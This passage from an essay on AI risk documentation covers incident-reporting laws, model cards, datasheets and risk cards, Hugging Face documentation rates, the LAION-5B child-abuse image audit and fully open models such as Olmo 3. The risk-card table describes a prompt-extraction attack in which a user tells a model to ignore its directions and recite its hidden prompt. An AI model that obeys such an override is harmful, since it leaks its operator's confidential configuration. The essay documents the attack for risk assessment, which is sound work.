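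Courts may well accept a duty to report to a regulator more readily than a duty to publish, since companies already send confidential reports to tax offices, banking supervisors and medicines agencies. Legislators therefore have a reason to choose confidential reporting even when publication would be more useful.

### Results so far

No official incident summaries are available yet. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and the California Office of Emergency Services' register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

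The most prominent enforcement action concerns the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The accusation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not a late or missing report. Suing over reporting would be difficult if SB 53 didn't cover the incident.

California's first summary may be short. The emergency office has to combine the incidents and remove the names, and only a few companies are large enough to have much to report. If the office received just one report in 2026, even a sentence about what happened could identify the company, so the office might publish little more than the number of reports.

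## Is it enough to document only open models and datasets?

Most disputes over redactions and trade secrets concern proprietary systems, so one compromise is for developers and researchers to publish risk documentation only for models and datasets that anyone can obtain, while companies keep assessments of their proprietary ones private. Nobody would have to give up a secret, because anyone can already examine released datasets and model weights. Companies could still use the published material to check their own products.

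Documenting only open models and datasets protects the public only if people actually write the documentation and what they learn from open models also applies to closed ones. Both conditions are only partly met.

### Model cards and datasheets

A model card describes one model. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, partly inspired by nutrition labels. On Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, a full card covers the model's training, test results, intended uses, limitations and environmental impact, and explains how to start using it. If developers released an open medical model, its card would be the natural place to say that they had checked doses only in English and French.

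A datasheet describes a dataset through questions and answers. The nonprofit LAION wrote one for LAION-5B, its collection of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. In the appendix to the paper *LAION-5B*, LAION answered more than fifty questions about why it built the dataset, how it collected the links and who paid for the work. Hugging Face has a shorter format, the dataset card, with a section for social impact, biases and other limitations.

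Each format describes a single model or dataset. If ten models share a flaw, ten developers have to discover and document it separately. A risk card describes a risk, so one card can cover all ten models.

### A risk card, field by field

Derczynski and colleagues proposed risk cards in 2023 and gave prompt extraction as one of two worked examples. The prompt here means the hidden instructions a company puts in front of each user's question.

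| Field | What it asks for | Entry for prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short name for the risk | Prompt extraction |
| Description | What happens, in what kind of application, and to whom | A model reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration |
| Categorisation | Where the risk belongs in published lists of harms | Inferring private information; information harms |
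| Harm types | Who could suffer which kind of harm | Developer: social and financial; provider of the model: legal |
| Harm references | Evidence of the harm, and places where it is illegal | A blog post and a tweet |
| Actions required for harm | What has to happen before anyone suffers | An outsider extracts the information, recognises what it is and acts on it |
| Sample prompt and output | A real example, if possible | A user tells the model to ignore its directions and return the first 50 words of its prompt, and it recites them |
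| Notes | Anything else | Empty |

The field for required actions helps keep a card from overstating a risk. A chatbot may invent instructions that look real, and even real ones may be worthless to a competitor. Derczynski and colleagues mention one extraction that leaked nothing of value.

They also want every card to cite evidence of harm or describe a realistic scenario, and they left risks without a documentable harm out of their first set. The Swahili painkiller doses would easily qualify. The child who swallows the dose is harder to fit into the harm field, because the format lists developers, providers, readers, publishers and people the text describes, but has no separate entry for someone hurt because a reader acted on the text.

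### Public cards and private assessments

Derczynski and colleagues advise against naming the model that produced a sample output. Models change so fast that the example would soon misrepresent the named model, and a working prompt for a particular product would help people misuse it. The examples are illustrations, and an assessor should expect some of them to fail. For their first set of cards, the researchers used models from OpenAI, Cohere and the research group EleutherAI, without saying which model produced which output.

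This separates general knowledge of a risk from findings about one company's product. Suppose a public card describes wrong medicine doses in languages with little medical text. The maker of the medical chatbot could use it as follows:

1. It defines what it is assessing: the current Android app, including its filters and hidden instructions, when parents in Kenya use it.
2. It selects this card and any others that fit the app.
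3. It finds assessors who can recognise a wrong dose in Swahili, preferably from outside the company, because a company that assesses itself has a conflict of interest.
4. The assessors start from the sample question, vary it, and record every attempt, including those that produced a correct answer.
5. They write a private report with the app's version, the questions and the 6% error rate.
6. The company adds a general lesson to the public card.

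The lesson might be that errors are more common when a parent gives the child's age but not weight. Other developers could test for this immediately, without learning the first company's name or error rate.

The method is slow because Derczynski and colleagues want people to do the probing by hand. That makes sense in a case like this one, since software for detecting harmful text works poorly in languages with little data. But manual assessment is expensive for a small company, and reading harmful output for hours is hard on the assessors.

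A parent in Mombasa wouldn't learn the company's name or error rate either. The card could make parents more careful with medical chatbots in general, but they wouldn't know from it whether to stop using this one. Outsiders also can't check an example if they don't know which model produced it.

The sixth step is the weakest because it is voluntary. By then the company has paid for the work, and sharing the lesson mostly helps its competitors. If companies skip this step, the public cards will omit the risks that only companies have seen.

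### Do developers write the documentation?

In October 2022, 43% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). By July 2024, 60% of 765,973 models had one, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to read the public information on every model with more than 100 downloads. The table also includes *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, which covers only the most popular models.

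| Study | Date of data | Sample | Share with information on limits or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 model cards | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 model cards | 14% had a section on risks, limitations, bias or misuse |
| *Current Model Cards* | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |
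| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models | 16.7% had recorded limitations, 9.8% a safety-risk assessment |

The 14% figure for 2024 greatly overstates how many cards document risks. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 52,983 still contained the template's unanswered request for information. Rao and colleagues found real content in only 9,668 cards, or about 2% of all cards. Much of that content was copied, and only 2,672 cards had a risk section that differed from all the others.

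The 2026 figures from Erfan and colleagues may be too low. Their program found a meaningful description for only 211 of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe and suggests that the program missed text a person could have read. The studies' methods also differ too much for the table to show a trend. However, Rao and colleagues ran the same search on the 2022 cards and found that the share with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%. They suspect that many newer models are modified versions of well-known ones, and that the developers of the modified versions reuse the original text.

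These averages overstate the problem for most users, because many poorly documented models are rarely downloaded. In 2022, models with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and 39% of the 100 most popular cards had a limitations section. The pattern is stronger for datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards from March 2023. All the recommended sections were complete in 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

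Even the popular cards cover risk poorly. In the top 100 dataset cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1% of the text. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared several repositories and found that none included an analysis of how a dataset might affect the people in it. The 75.2% for popular models in January 2026 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is based mainly on a search for safety-related keywords, which a card can contain without reporting any tests.

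Open-weight developers also rarely disclose in any standard way whether a model was trained on another model's output. If an open medical model's Swahili advice came from training on another developer's chatbot, a hospital that downloaded the model probably couldn't tell.

Developers also tend to write about different risks from those that reach the news. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with events in the AI Incident Database. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks that developers mentioned and 27% of the incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up 4% of the mentions and 22% of the incidents. The database reflects press attention, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, developers do seem to write mostly about what they can see in their own tests, and scams depend on what other people do with the model later.

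Lack of time probably isn't the main obstacle to writing a basic card. For an experiment in November 2022, one of Liang's co-authors, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models, so a good card may also attract users. *RiskRAG* (2025) introduces a tool that drafts risk sections from other cards and past incidents. Developers in the study said they usually concentrate on technical details and overlook the risks. Such a tool can remind them that medical models make dosing errors, but someone still has to test whether a particular model does.

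### What an audit found in LAION-5B

A researcher who inspected LAION-5B, an open dataset, found a serious problem that no datasheet had mentioned. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began his inspection in September 2023, after another researcher saw keywords in the dataset that suggested it contained images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators.

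Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used other software to find new candidates. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images. They reported matches to the American clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008.

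LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later (LAION, 2024). It had compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. It thinks over half of the 2,236 were already dead. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million other entries that contained suspicious words and that its software rated as very probably unsafe.

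LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, but this applies only to images its partners already knew about, because a fingerprint can't match an abuse image that nobody has reported. The cleaned dataset is much safer than the original, but it may still contain such images.

LAION had documented the original dataset more thoroughly than most developers do. Its datasheet warned of sexually explicit and abusive content and said that nobody should use the dataset unmodified to build production models. The answers on disturbing and sensitive content didn't mention child abuse images, presumably because LAION believed its filters had caught them. The warning about production had little force, because LAION released its list of links under a licence that allows commercial use. Permissive licences, which generally don't let a developer forbid particular uses, are also common among open models. In January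 2026, 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded open models had one.

The author of a datasheet can only write down what they know. Because the data was public, Thiel could find images that LAION had missed. A rule requiring documentation but not access would have left those images in place.

### Does the compromise penalise openness?

LAION went without its main dataset for eight months, and newspapers around the world linked it to child abuse. Companies with private image collections faced nothing similar. LAION's datasheet mentions two such collections, one of 400 million images at OpenAI and one of 6.6 billion at Google. They may be cleaner or worse than LAION-5B, but no outsider could run Thiel's test on them.

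A duty to document only open resources would add to this imbalance. Suppose two developers each collect a billion images from the same websites, and each collection contains 400 illegal ones. The developer that publishes its collection has to document it, and risks a scandal if somebody finds the illegal images. The other can avoid both by keeping its collection closed. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to keep its next collection closed too, and if it did, the public would lose both the dataset and its documentation.

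One fair argument for asking more of open developers is that nobody can recall what they release. LAION could take down its own copies of its dataset, but not everyone else's. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for making explicit images, stayed easily accessible until Runway ML removed it in late August 2024. It's reasonable to demand careful checks before release when mistakes are this hard to undo.

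Openness also has advantages for the developer. LAION got a skilled audit for free, and anyone with a copy of the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed. LAION still believes that open datasets are the safest kind because anybody can inspect them, but it complained that it had learned of the audit from Bloomberg one day before publication. The complaint is reasonable, since the dataset included working links to illegal images. Private notice would have let LAION take the dataset offline before people learned from the news where to find the images.

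It is fair to ask open developers for documentation, but other developers shouldn't be excused, particularly because the same check works on private data. LAION matched fingerprints without opening any suspect images. A company could do this with a secret dataset and publish how many images it checked, how many fingerprints it used and how many matches it removed. Readers would have to trust the counts, but competitors would learn almost nothing from them.

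### What complete documentation allows

A few developers publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. Ai2 released the finished models, copies from each stage of training, the code, the logs, and the training data. The main training mix has about 6 trillion tokens, and Ai2 also published the pool of 9 trillion tokens it selected them from.

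If someone had built the medical chatbot on such a model, researchers could investigate the Swahili doses by searching the data for a faulty translation and putting the same question to the intermediate copies to see at which stage the error appeared. They could then correct the suspect passages and train a small model on one of the samples that Ai2 provides for cheaper experiments. If the error disappeared, that would be good evidence that those passages had caused it. Finding a matching passage would only be a clue, because the model may have learned the wrong dose elsewhere.

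Complete documentation also helps researchers deal with contaminated tests. Ettinger and colleagues describe research in which open-weight models improved as much from spurious rewards as from rewards for correct answers. One explanation is that the undisclosed training data already contained the test questions. For Olmo 3, they could search the earlier training data and remove overlapping questions before running similar experiments. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier version, notes that researchers have used fully open models to study memorisation.

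Other fully open releases followed in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one whose developers published the data mixtures and a copy of the model from every major stage. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reports the release of six models. Full openness doesn't require a developer to publish everything it collects. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* says the developers of the Swiss models removed personal information and respected requests not to use content.

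These projects are still exceptions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. One reason is probably fear of competitors and lawsuits, which also keeps proprietary datasets closed. Training the larger Olmo 3 model was comparatively cheap, at about $2.75 million in computing time by Ettinger and colleagues' estimate, which excludes any substantial new research.

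### What carries over to proprietary models

Whether a finding about an open model applies to a closed one depends on the cause of the flaw. The finding applies most directly when a company has built its product on that open model. It also likely applies when both models were trained on the same data, such as the Common Crawl archive, which LAION filtered and OpenAI lists among its sources. A badly translated dosing table in that archive could cause errors in both models.

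How often the flaw appears is much harder to predict. Suppose an open model gives the wrong dose in 10% of its Swahili answers. One company builds a product on it and adds a filter that catches four out of five wrong doses, which cuts the error rate to 2%. Another trains the model further on poor translations, and the rate rises to 15%. The public finding gave both companies good reason to test Swahili, but a parent who assumed a 10% error rate would overestimate the risk of the first product and underestimate that of the second.

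Findings from open models don't carry over to a closed model if no open model can yet do what it does. According to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on a leading index were all closed on 1 September 2026, and the next four were open. On average, open models were about four months behind. Mozilla campaigns for openness and may prefer to see a small gap, but even four months matters when the danger is new. Under the compromise, Anthropic could have kept the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview secret in April 2026. If open models were four months behind, the first public documentation of such an ability might have come in August.

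The compromise also leaves out most of the products people use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to proprietary chatbots, and few will download a model or read its card. A good public risk card would have helped the pharmacist in Mombasa persuade the company's engineers that the Swahili doses were a known kind of error. But the 6% error rate would have stayed in a private report, and parents would have kept asking the chatbot how much painkiller to give.
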